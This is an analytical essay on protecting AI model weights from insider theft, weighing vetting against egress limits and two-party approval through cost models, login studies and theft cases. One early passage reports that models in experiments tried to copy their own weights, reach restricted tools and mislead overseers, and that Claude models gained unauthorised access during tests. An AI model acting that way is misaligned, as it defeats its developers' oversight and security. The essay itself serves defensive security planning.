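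AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, are a newer case. Developers increasingly give them permissions like an engineer's. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that organisations should treat such models as potential insiders. In experiments, models have tried to copy their own weights, gain access to restricted tools and mislead the people overseeing them, though Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use. They wrote for the US government, whose insider-threat rules mostly define an insider as a person. A private laboratory's vetting programme has the same gap, because record checks look for things like debts, arrests and foreign relatives, which an agent does not have.

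Pistillo and colleagues propose vetting models as well as staff, by testing the models under adversarial conditions before granting them access and then monitoring them continuously. This would be a second vetting programme with its own methods and budget, and money spent on checking staff would contribute nothing to it. An egress limit, by contrast, applies to an agent as soon as the developer runs it on the protected system. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic accordingly lists weight security among the measures that would block harmful actions by its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on a later report, attributes changes throughout that report, including in its appendix on weight security, to the models' growing skill at hacking.

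Two-party authorization may offer less protection when one copy of an AI model writes a change and another copy approves it, because both may have the same fault, much as two employees may work for the same outside group. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mostly in less sensitive files. For anything involving the weights, the second party should be a person.

Recent incidents show that restrictions on agents can fail through simple mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, the earliest case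 went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

None of these cases involved stolen weights, and a developer may watch its weight servers more closely than a test environment. Still, an insider could take out about 450 gigabytes in three months under an egress limit of 5 gigabytes a day, which is nearly half of the 1,000-gigabyte model. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

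These other threats can change which measure looks cheaper. Let A be the number of attempts each year by outsiders with stolen logins and by AI agents. The formula becomes:

Expected annual loss = (N × q × (1 − d) + A) × s × D

Vetting reduces only the first term in the brackets, while restrictions lower s and so reduce the whole sum. The imaginary developer faced 0.1 insider attempts a year, and restrictions prevented $2 of loss per dollar spent, compared with $5 for vetting. If A, the number of attempts a year by outsiders and agents, is also 0.1, vetting still prevents $5 per dollar, but restrictions now prevent $4. The two are equal at A = 0.15, so restrictions prevent more loss per dollar if outsiders and agents together make more than one and a half times as many attempts as dishonest staff.

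This calculation assumes that the restrictions hinder everyone equally. They may work better against someone with a single stolen password, who can't talk a colleague into approving a request, and worse against a skilled hacking group or a capable agent that finds a flaw in the server. A developer should also exclude from A any attempts that its other defences would stop.

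## What access restrictions cost in engineering and lost research time

In the running example, the imaginary developer pays $20 million a year for egress limits and two-party authorization, ten times what it pays for vetting. That price combines four costs. The developer pays once to build the restrictions, as engineers rewrite research tools and move the weights onto guarded servers. It pays every year to run them, through software licences, monitoring staff and repairs. Researchers lose working time when they log in, wait for approval or use a slower tool. Finally, the restrictions delay some research and prevent some altogether.

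The security department's budget includes the cost of building and running access restrictions, but not the time and research lost to them. A developer that looks only at that budget will underestimate their total cost.

### The cost of lost time

A simple formula gives the cost of lost time:

Yearly cost = people affected × hours each person loses a year × value of an hour

If 1,000 researchers each lose ten minutes a day over 230 working days, each loses about 38 hours a year. At an assumed $300 an hour, that costs the developer $11.5 million a year. If only 50 people lose that time, it costs $575,000.

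The $300 is close to the hourly cost of a researcher in the earlier examples, which is $272 for someone who costs $500,000 a year and works 230 eight-hour days. An hour of research may well be worth more than that, since developers hire researchers hoping their work will earn more than their pay. At $300 an hour, the imaginary developer's $20 million could consist of $11.5 million in lost time and $8.5 million for 17 security engineers at $500,000 each.

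| People affected | One minute a day | Ten minutes a day | One hour a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.15 million | $11.5 million | $69 million |
| 50 | $57,500 | $575,000 | $3.45 million |

Losing an hour a day from each of 50 people costs the developer less than losing ten minutes a day from each of 1,000. The costs would be equal if each of the 50 lost three hours and 20 minutes a day.

The price of a security product matters much less than the research time lost to restrictions. A licence at $500 per researcher per year costs as much as losing 26 seconds of her time each working day. For a developer with 1,000 researchers, doubling that price would add $500,000 a year, while slowing down only 50 of them instead of all 1,000 would save $10.9 million a year.

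However, access restrictions can affect many more people than those on the access list. When a developer takes 950 researchers off the list, those researchers have to use the model through a protected interface. If the interface slows each of them down by two minutes a day, the lost time is worth $2.2 million a year in total, nearly four times as much as if 50 people with direct access each lost ten minutes a day.

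### What studies of logins have measured

Most of the measured evidence on security friction concerns logins. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) studied two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, using nine months of records from 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, nearly all of them students. Users took an average of 9.3 seconds to approve a login on their phones. This figure is better for estimating costs than the 7.8 seconds Prapty and Tsudik prefer, because theirs leaves out the slowest 5 percent of approvals, which also take up users' time. At 9.3 seconds per approval, a researcher who approves five logins a day spends about three hours a year on them, worth $900.

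*Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability* (Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues, 2020) analysed 37.5 million login records from the University of Illinois and the University of California, Berkeley. It combined the number of logins with timings from earlier experiments to estimate that two-factor login took the average user 22.7 minutes a year at Illinois and 15.6 minutes at Berkeley. Ten minutes a day is at least 100 times as much. The university averages are probably too low for a full-time researcher, though, because about 35 percent of users at Illinois and 20 percent at Berkeley logged in less than once a month.

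Failed logins can take more time than successful ones. Prapty and Tsudik found that 4.35 percent of logins failed because the user didn't complete the second step, and Reynolds and colleagues found a failure rate of more than one in 20. In the second study, most errors took about a minute to resolve, but for a fifth of users the next successful login usually came hours or days later. Some of them may have had no urgent reason to log in again. But a researcher locked out of her experiment for an afternoon loses more time than she spends on ordinary approvals in a year.

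A smaller study looked at people whose work is closer to AI research. In *Authentication Diary Study*, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) asked staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government research agency, to record every time they had to prove their identity over 24 hours. The 23 participants, 13 of them researchers with a computer science background, recorded an average of 23 events each. Most events involved a password, though some people also noted showing a badge at the gate.

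Steves and colleagues used a model of keystrokes and mouse movements to estimate that a typical email login took about 14 seconds. At that rate, all 23 events would take a little over five minutes a day. Ordinary logins alone therefore probably can't account for ten lost minutes a day. A developer whose researchers lose that much should look for other causes, such as slow tools and waits for approval.

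Login time does not include the effort of returning to the interrupted task. Steves and colleagues cite research showing that switching tasks harms concentration for some time afterwards. If each of five daily logins also takes away a minute of concentration, the yearly loss rises from three hours to 22.

Staff are also unreliable judges of how much time they lose. Before the study, many of the NIST participants expected to authenticate much more than 20 times, and several later said they had authenticated far less often than expected. A developer that surveys its researchers about lost time may therefore get overestimates.

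Companies that sell login products publish higher estimates, which deserve less weight because high figures help them sell. Twosense says employees lose about 19 hours a year to security procedures of all kinds. Imprivata (2025) claims clinicians lose 45 minutes per shift to slow or repeated logins, which it says adds up to more than six hours in a 40-hour week, although five eight-hour shifts would give only 3.75 hours.

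In HYPR's *The Cost of Login Time When Seconds Add Up*, another vendor's estimate, a designer describes a bank with 100,000 tellers who each unlocked a computer about 100 times a day, at five seconds a time. Each teller lost only about eight minutes a day, but at $15 an hour the total came to nearly $55 million a year. The estimate assumes that tellers would otherwise have spent every five-second interval on useful work, which is doubtful.

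### Waiting for approval, and research that never happens

Two-party authorization takes time from both the engineer who requests access and the person who approves it. In the earlier example, 100 engineers made 10,400 requests a year for access to the weights. If each request leaves an engineer idle for 15 minutes, the waiting costs $780,000 a year. If the approver spends five minutes reading each request, that costs another $260,000. An approver who spends ten seconds on each request and approves them all costs only about $9,000 a year, but provides almost no protection.

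Delays can also leave expensive equipment idle. Suppose a researcher has reserved 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each and can't start her experiment until someone approves it. Each hour she waits wastes $2,000 of computing power as well as her own time. A developer can avoid much of this cost by asking for approval before it assigns the processors.

The research that people abandon is harder to count. Two of the NIST participants had given up their work laptops because of the disk encryption login. Others worked from home less, travelled less or checked their email less often while away, to avoid a remote login that required several codes and passwords. One no longer looked for software projects with other institutions because security rules made exchanging code too difficult.

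Login records don't capture any of these losses. When someone abandons a task to avoid a login, the records show one fewer login, so the system appears to take less staff time. A developer could learn more by comparing how many experiments its teams finish before and after a new restriction, although other changes during that period could also affect the number.

A short delay to an important project could cost more than all the lost minutes. Suppose a new model will bring in $2 billion a year until a competitor overtakes it on a date the developer can't influence. If restrictions delay the model's release by one week, the developer loses about $38 million in revenue, more than three times the $11.5 million from the earlier example. But many restrictions delay work that isn't holding up a release, in which case the loss may be close to zero. Lost research is therefore the least predictable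 of the four costs.

### The compliance budget

Friction can also reduce the protection a restriction is meant to provide. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the effort a rule demands against what they gain from following it, and will put only limited effort into security that doesn't help them do their jobs. Beautement and colleagues call this limit the compliance budget. Each new demand uses up some of it, and people who have none left stop complying.

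Seventeen interviews are enough to show that some people reason this way, but too few to measure how much effort they will tolerate. The NIST study offers partial support. Its participants took security seriously and mostly left work undone rather than break rules, but several reused one password across many systems, although their training had encouraged different ones.

Unofficial copies of the weights are a bigger risk to an AI developer than reused passwords, and a slow official system gives researchers more reason to make such copies. In the running example, the restrictions cut s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.5 to 0.1. If a quarter of would-be thieves can reach an unofficial copy, where s is still 0.5, the average rises to 0.2. The remaining expected loss then doubles from $10 million to $20 million a year, while the developer still pays the full cost of the restrictions.

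The danger is smaller when a restriction doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to comply. An egress limit enforced by hardware works just as well when researchers resent it, provided no copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Two-party authorization is more vulnerable because an approver can click the button without reading the request.

Beautement and colleagues recommend that organisations save their employees' effort for the rules that matter most. For a developer, that could mean dropping frequent password changes and short automatic lockouts on ordinary office systems, so that staff have more patience for the few checks that protect the weights. Nearly half of the NIST participants complained about computers that locked after 15 minutes without use. Removing such a lock makes it easier for a passer-by to use an unattended machine, but that risk is small if the machine can't reach the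 weights.

### What comparable government programmes cost

Government budgets give some idea of what access restrictions cost to build and run. US agencies are moving to zero-trust security, in which a system checks each request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. The Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* requests $76.2 million for this work on its unclassified systems, $44.3 million more than existing funding. The department has about 160,000 users, so the total is about $476 per user. Software accounts for about four-fifths of the increase.

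At the same rate, a laboratory with 1,000 staff would pay $476,000 a year, but it would probably pay considerably more because engineering costs don't fall in proportion to the number of users. The department's total includes about $16.7 million for its own staff and the extra contractors it wants to hire. A laboratory with 1,000 users would need fewer people for the same work, but certainly more than a 160th as many.

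The department also requests $66.1 million to bring zero trust and other upgrades to its national security systems outside the FBI. It expects the cost to fall by $51.2 million the following year, when it will spend much less on software. This implies a cost of about $51 million to build the system and $15 million a year to run it. If the system lasts five years, building and running it would cost an average of about $25 million a year.

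The running costs of access restrictions are hard to cut later. The Department of Justice warns that without the requested increase for its unclassified systems, it would have to give up the licences for its central login service, shut down its new network controls and stop using software that detects attacks on its devices. The department is asking for money, so it has reason to describe the consequences starkly. But a developer would also lose much of its protection if it built restrictions during a profitable year and stopped maintaining them when money ran short.

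These budgets are only a partial guide to the cost of protecting model weights. Zero trust covers some of what a developer needs, such as secure logins, limits on which systems each person can reach, and good records of who did what. It doesn't include a hardware cap on a weight server's output, or an interface that lets researchers study a model without being able to copy it. The developer would have to design much of that itself. The department's budget also leaves out the time its lawyers and agents lose to the new controls, which could easily be worth more than the software costs.

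Broader figures are even less helpful because they cover far more than access restrictions. For example, the federal government proposes to spend $12 billion on cybersecurity for all its civilian agencies in fiscal 2027, about the same as in each of the two previous years, according to GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*.

### What the highest security levels would demand

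RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic know-how gives the fullest account of how strict security would change researchers' daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two of the report's five security levels to add little burden, since they largely follow good industry practice. Staff would begin to notice the constraints at level 3, where they could no longer use their own devices for AI research or plug in removable drives. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works.

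| Part of working life | Level 4 | Added at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Only from approved, fixed locations | None on protected ideas |
| Travel and private life | Strict rules on foreign travel; staff report relationships and submit publications for review | Further travel restrictions; possibly living quarters on site |
| Work across teams | Encryption separates each team's protected information | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive teams |
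| Buildings and tools | No wireless internet in secure areas; no AI coding assistants that run outside the organisation | Isolated, shielded buildings with the highest physical protection |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the level 5 rule against working in more than one sensitive team would be especially hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The rules would also apply without exception when systems broke down, so a fault that takes an hour to fix today might stop work for much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some of the measures could take years to prepare and might need government support.

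Suppose rules like these made 1,000 researchers 10 percent less productive. At $300 an hour, the lost time would cost the imaginary developer about $55 million a year, more than its entire expected loss of $50 million from theft. Even perfect protection would then cost more than it saved, unless the developer also counted the harm a theft would do to other people. Applying the same rules to only 50 people would cost $2.8 million a year.

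Protecting weights should disrupt research less than protecting ideas does, because weights are easier to contain. A developer doesn't have to protect both equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2, where most researchers could still travel, work from home and talk freely to colleagues. Protecting weights can still be a considerable burden, which may be one reason Anthropic has doubts about isolated networks.

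The experts in the RAND study generally agreed that security is needed and that the strictest measures are expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justify the costs in particular organisations. Their agreement on high costs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only one of the 20 participants in RAND's workshop had expertise in AI research. Security specialists know what the measures require, but researchers would be better judges of how much work the measures would prevent.

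### Restrictions that slow people down less

Security engineers often reply that poor design causes much of this friction, and the evidence on logins supports them. In the timings that Reynolds and colleagues used, logging in took 9.7 seconds with a physical security key, 18.4 seconds with a code and 20.8 seconds with a phone call. A researcher who logs in five times a day would save nearly three hours a year by switching from codes to a key, worth more than $800. Security keys also protect better, because they check that the user is on the real website and not an attacker's copy. *From TOTPs to Security Keys* (Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski, 2025), a study of such keys in a company, likewise notes that codes strain employees and leave companies open to phishing.

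Some login conveniences save little time. Berkeley let users skip the second login step for 30 days on a device they had already used, while Illinois required it every time. Users at the two universities still went through the second step about equally often, because other settings, such as how quickly each website logged them out, also affected this. Reynolds and colleagues found in simulations that extending the 30 days would bring diminishing returns. A developer that wants to reduce logins would need to consider the settings on all its systems together.

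Steves and colleagues estimated that software which stores and fills in passwords would cut an email login from about 14 seconds to 5. They based this estimate on a model, not on timing real users. If all 23 events in a NIST participant's day were shortened by as much, the participant would save about 13 hours a year.

Better design matters even more for egress limits, which can make some research impossible. In RAND's example, a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour would take 104 days to send a researcher one gigabyte of measurements from inside a model. If she can analyse the measurements on the protected server, she may only need to take out a 100-kilobyte chart, which takes 15 minutes. This keeps the limit just as strict, but it requires the developer to build good analysis tools inside the protected system.

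Good design costs more to build but saves some of the lost time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many people use the system. Suppose better tools cost $5 million to build and save each user five minutes a day. With 1,000 users, they save $5.75 million a year and pay for themselves in less than 11 months, but with 50 users they save $287,500 a year and take more than 17 years to pay for themselves. A developer should therefore spend most of its design effort on the interface that hundreds of researchers use, and can accept a clumsier system for the few people who handle the weights directly.

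## What insider-incident records say about each measure

Whether vetting or access restrictions would prevent more theft depends partly on how insiders behave. Some show warning signs, some need access they don't have, and some copy material they can already access. Three large collections of incidents contain evidence on these behaviors, but none is about model weights and each leaves out many cases.

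### Three collections and how cases get into them

The best-known collection of insider-incident records belongs to CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that has gathered more than 1,000 insider crimes since 2002. CERT includes a case if the crime took place in the United States, an American court dealt with it, and court files or press reports give enough detail. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) studied 48 cases in which staff took confidential or proprietary information such as source code, designs or customer lists. They warned that nobody could generalise from these cases with any confidence.

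The British collection comes from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that advised companies on security. Its 2013 study covered about 120 cases from public and private employers, who could share details only of insiders they had discovered. The cases vary more than CERT's 48 thefts. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, a related guide, lists fraud, sabotage and illegal lookups of records alongside the removal of sensitive information. It also lists insiders helping outside hackers break in, which would worry an AI developer.

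The largest and most recent set of incident records is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Nearly 100 organisations contributed data, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. Insiders who misused their access caused 766 of the breaches, or between 3 and 4 percent.

Verizon gives convenience as the motive in 60 percent of those 766, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home, so most were not thefts in the ordinary sense. Money was the motive in 33 percent and espionage in 4 percent. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a higher figure for insider involvement, 12 percent of breaches, but that includes honest mistakes such as sending a letter to the wrong address. A developer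 that used the 12 percent to estimate its risk of theft would be counting those mistakes too.

None of the collections gives q, the yearly chance that a person with access attempts a theft. Calculating q would require the number of people who had access and stole nothing, which no one recorded.

### Thieves on their way out

CERT's clearest finding is that more than half of the 48 thieves stole something within a month of resigning. Moore and colleagues divided the cases into 27 in which one person acted mainly alone and 21 in which a leader, inside or outside the company, organised the theft.

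| Share of cases | Acting alone (27) | With a leader (21) | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Took material from their own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Showed dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% | 23% |
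| Deceived the employer about the theft | 22% | 43% | 31% |

Suppose a tenth of a developer's 1,000 staff leave each year. On any given day, about eight of them are in their last month. If CERT's figure held, those eight would account for 56 percent of thefts, nearly 70 times their share of the staff. By comparison, the background check in the earlier base-rate example flagged thieves 25 times as often as honest people. The real ratio for departing staff is probably lower than 70, because employers look hardest at the computers of people who leave for a competitor.

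A record check would miss this signal, because an offer from a rival company doesn't appear in court files or on a credit report. The employer learns that an employee is leaving when she resigns, and can then review its logs.

CERT researchers proposed this. Moore, McIntire and colleagues tried to work out how far back an employer should look (*Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, 2013). Of the 93 intellectual property thefts then in the database, 26 were suitable and dated to the day. Moore and colleagues fitted a curve to the time between each thief's last theft and departure, then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of cases. About 70 percent of last thefts fell in the 60 days before departure, and slightly more than 30 percent in the last three weeks.

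The curve fits the data poorly, as Moore and colleagues acknowledged. It puts about 46 percent of last thefts in the final 30 days, but a direct count of the 48 earlier cases gave 56 percent. Both figures measure the same thing, because anyone who stole in the final 30 days also committed his last theft then.

The claim that such reviews could catch 70 percent of thieves is also too strong, because it assumes that the reviewer recognises every theft in the logs. Moore and colleagues left it to later research to find out how to tell theft from ordinary work, and in 2013 they knew of no organisation that had tried the method. Verizon now reports that a simple review of activity when someone with sensitive access leaves "has caught numerous breaches in our dataset", though it doesn't say how many, or how often such reviews missed one.

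These reviews are cheap. If 100 people have access to the weights and ten leave each year, spending two days of a $250,000-a-year specialist's time on each departure would cost about $22,000 a year. But a review after a theft is less useful for weights than for a customer list, because an employer can still sue before a rival makes much use of the list.

An employer could instead remove access on the day someone resigns. If employees give two weeks' notice, the curve suggests this would prevent at most a quarter of the last thefts, and thieves who knew the rule would copy first and resign afterwards. An egress limit makes that harder. Under the 5-gigabyte daily limit in the earlier example, someone who started copying a 1,000-gigabyte model 30 days before leaving would get only 15 percent of it. That might be enough if a tenth of the model is useful, but a limit of half a gigabyte a day would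 reduce the share to 1.5 percent.

### People who turned after joining

In 76 percent of the cases in the British study, the insider saw an opportunity after taking the job, while only 6 percent had joined intending to abuse their access. These figures are the best support in the incident records for checking staff again after hiring.

Deliberate infiltration may have become more common since 2013. Verizon's review of the year reports that Amazon had stopped more than 1,800 attempts by North Korean workers to get remote jobs, and cites an unusual typing delay as the sign. Most of these attempts presumably failed, so they can't be compared with the 6 percent. But the typing delay suggests that an employer can detect some infiltrators from how their computers behave, without looking at their records.

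Repeated checks help only if an employee who becomes a threat shows some sign of it. CERT counted job dissatisfaction more directly than any other warning sign and found it in 23 percent of the thefts. It usually followed a refused raise, promotion or transfer. A manager would know about the refusal, but it would not appear in the court and credit records that a monitoring firm checks.

The earlier guess that continuous vetting would stop 25 percent of thieves assumed that half of them have a visible problem well in advance. If only 23 percent do, vetting would stop about 12 percent, and the laboratory would need managers to report unhappy staff. The 23 percent could be too low, because some thieves may have shown other signs or complained without anyone mentioning it in court.

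The organised thefts showed more signs. Moore and colleagues found something suspicious in the insider's behaviour or computer use in all 21. One insider had travelled abroad and logged in remotely for several years while claiming sick leave. But investigators recognised these signs after the crime, and many honest people travel or log in from unusual places. Luckey and colleagues likewise said that most approaches to behavioural monitoring have little or no data on what is normal.

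An arrest record is a weak signal of insider risk. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Insider Threats* (2005) quotes a study in which 30 percent of insiders had previously been arrested. The study was about people who sabotaged computer systems, so it may not apply to thieves. Arrests are also common among Americans in general. Researchers estimated in 2012 that at least three in ten had been arrested by the age of 23 for something worse than a minor traffic offence. Engineers probably have fewer arrests than the general population, so an arrest might still slightly raise the odds that an engineer is a threat.

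About one employee in 500 had opened extremist, violent or exploitative material on a work computer, according to a Verizon contributor that sells software for finding such material. Verizon argues that these employees are easier to blackmail. A laboratory with 1,000 staff would expect to find two, and interviewing two people a year is feasible, but nobody has shown that such employees steal more often than others.

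### Using access they already had

Nearly four-fifths of the thieves in CERT's 48 cases took material from their own area of work. Channel Insider's *IP Thieves An Insider Job* reports that 75 percent took material they were authorised to access, though the two sources probably draw on many of the same cases. Dawn Cappelli, one of the CERT researchers, told Silicon UK that these thieves typically work at their desks during normal hours, with programmers taking the code they have been writing.

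CERT's figures weaken the case for one kind of access restriction, trimming the access list, because that won't stop a programmer from stealing code she needs for her job. But permission to use something doesn't have to include permission to copy it, and most of these employers gave their staff both. The figures are therefore a stronger argument for limits on copying, such as protected interfaces, than for cuts to the access list, at least for people who can't work without the material.

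Thieves had to take extra steps where employers had divided up access. In 52 percent of the organised thefts, the lead insider was authorised to see only part of what he wanted, and usually recruited colleagues to get the rest. One woman asked her supervisor to put her on a special project that gave her access to highly sensitive information, and left the country with a company laptop a few weeks later.

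Dividing access did not prevent those thefts, since the database includes only cases in which a crime took place. It did make them more conspicuous, because each extra recruit could have refused or reported the plan. But Moore and colleagues also observe that people who have put effort into a scheme are less likely to back out of it.

The organised cases are the best guide to a theft of weights for a foreign state, because they include all 12 of the insiders, out of 48, who meant to benefit a foreign government or company. Insiders in these cases planned further ahead, lied more and complained less than those who acted alone. A developer worried about foreign states should therefore rely less on signs of unhappiness and more on signs of planning.

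### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. He took no model weights. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* notes that the first indictment covered more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000.

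A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a federal judge threw out the espionage convictions in August but upheld those for theft. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, so the case may deter others less than the original charges did.

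Ding is pursuing an appeal, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding.

A record check on Linwei Ding would probably have found nothing before the theft began. He started uploading files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, which dates his talks with a Chinese technology company to about June. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the company's job offer several months after the first uploads. A search of Chinese company registers might have found the company he founded there in 2023, but by then he had uploaded most or all of the files. If Google had asked him about outside work, he would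 probably have lied, since prosecutors said he had an intern use his badge to make him seem to be in the office while he was in China.

A restriction on copying had a better chance of stopping Ding. According to the indictment, he pasted text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would probably have prevented this, but capping the volume of data would not have, because 2,000 pages of text take up only a few megabytes.

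Ding also does not fit CERT's pattern. The uploads at the centre of the case ended about eight months before he left, so a review of his last 60 days would have missed them. According to the indictment, Google noticed a further upload in December 2023 and accepted his signed assurance that he had deleted the files. It searched its older logs and found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company.

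### Four more cases and two questions

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, weeks before he resigned. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

The other three cases rest on allegations. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025. It alleges that, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares, he copied confidential files about its Grok model to a personal device shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily restricted his work for competitors but did not decide whether he had stolen anything.

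In 2025, Intel also sued an engineer it had laid off. Intel alleges in its complaint that its systems blocked him when he first tried to copy files to an external drive, but that he connected a different device five days later and took about 18,000 files.

In February 2026, American prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers, two of them formerly at Google, with stealing secrets about phone processors and sending some to Iran. Prosecutors say that Google detected one engineer's copying and cut off her access, and that she and her husband later photographed computer screens.

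For each case, the table lists whether a records check would have shown anything before the theft and whether a restriction on access or copying would have stopped it. Nearly all of these answers are guesses because nobody has tested them.

| Case | Legal basis | Would a record check have shown anything first? | Would a restriction have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Convicted of trade-secret theft; appealing | Probably not; his known Chinese business ties came later (guess) | Probably, by blocking uploads to personal accounts (guess) |
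| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Guilty plea, then pardon | Probably not (guess) | Probably, by blocking bulk downloads and external drives (guess) |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Civil suit; allegations | Probably not; xAI itself could have seen the share sales (guess) | Probably, by blocking copies to personal devices (guess) |
| Laid-off engineer, Intel | Civil suit; allegations | Probably not; the likely trigger was the layoff (guess) | In part; Intel says it blocked the first attempt but not the second |
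| Three engineers, Google and another firm | Criminal charges; allegations | Perhaps foreign travel, which many honest staff share (guess) | In part; limits on copying would not stop photographs (guess) |

Restrictions look far more effective in these cases, but five cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if record checks would flag 45 percent of such thieves, they would miss all five about one time in 20. Hindsight also makes restrictions look better, because it is easier to name a rule that would have blocked the route a thief took than to know whether he would have found another. Ding got round an existing control, as did the engineers in the Intel and Iran cases if the allegations are true.

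Credit checks also fit these cases poorly, because they screen for debt and debt is not a main factor in any of the accounts. Ding wanted to found a company, Levandowski was about to found one, and xAI describes a man who had just gained several million dollars.

Photographing a screen is a far less practical way to steal model weights than chip designs. One picture can capture a readable page of a chip design. A screen that displays 5,000 characters of raw data shows about 2,500 bytes of a model, so photographing one terabyte would take 400 million pictures, or about 63 years at one picture every five seconds around the clock.

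### Who is missing from the records

These collections include only cases that somebody noticed. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the Verizon report, explains that an attack is included only if it succeeds, someone detects it, it meets the criteria, and a contributor has the data. CERT also requires a court case, so it leaves out cases where the employer avoided publicity or let the thief go quietly.

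Insiders are especially likely to escape notice because they often use access their jobs require. Verizon's insider figures have recently fallen, from nearly 8 percent of breaches in the 2024 report. Verizon attributes part of the fall to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they can spot malicious staff, so it may be weak evidence that employees have become more honest.

Careless thieves are easier to catch, so they are overrepresented in incident records. Suppose that 200 people steal, half of them careless and half careful, and that employers catch and prosecute 40 percent of the careless thieves and 5 percent of the careful ones. The records then hold 45 cases, 40 of which involve careless thieves. Now suppose that a record check would have flagged 30 percent of the careless thieves and 5 percent of the careful ones, and that access restrictions would have stopped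 90 percent of the careless and 50 percent of the careful.

| | Apparent success in the 45 recorded cases | True success among all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Record check | 27% | 17.5% |
| Restrictions | 86% | 70% |

Insider-incident records make both measures look better than they are. With these invented numbers, the records overstate the value of vetting by more than half and the value of access restrictions by about a fifth, because a record check finds almost nothing on careful thieves.

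Incident records also understate the benefit of both measures, because a prevented theft usually leaves no crime to record. They probably understate the benefit of vetting more, because a blocked upload at least leaves a log entry that the company can count, as Intel's complaint shows.

Another limitation of these cases is that nearly all the thieves took documents, code or customer data, which are small and useful even in part. Levandowski's 14,000 files came to less than 10 gigabytes, so he could have taken them in two days under a limit of 5 gigabytes a day, whereas the model in the earlier example would take 200 days. The records therefore probably understate how well egress limits could protect weights. This problem doesn't affect the evidence on vetting, since a person's debts and grievances look the same whatever he plans to take.

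### Surveys of average cost

A developer may be tempted to use security companies' surveys of incident costs to estimate D, the damage from a theft. IBM's 2026 figure for the average cost of a data breach is $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). A 2025 Ponemon Institute survey, sponsored by the insider-risk company DTEX, put the yearly cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million for the average organisation.

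If a theft did $6 million of damage instead of $1 billion, the imaginary developer's expected loss would fall from $50 million to $300,000 a year, and neither vetting nor restrictions would be worth buying. IBM's average covers breaches of every kind, mostly by outsiders, and includes no loss comparable to that of a company's most valuable asset to a rival or a foreign state.

DTEX's figure is closer to the subject, but more than half of the incidents behind it came from carelessness, which background checks and second approvers are not mainly meant to prevent. It is also a total for each organisation, so it combines how often incidents happen with how much each one costs. IBM and DTEX also both sell security products.

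An accurate value for D would not show which measure prevents more theft per dollar, because D scales the benefit of both equally. The answer depends on how many thieves vetting removes in time and how many attempts restrictions defeat. A survey of what past incidents cost doesn't measure either of these.

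## A worked comparison for one developer

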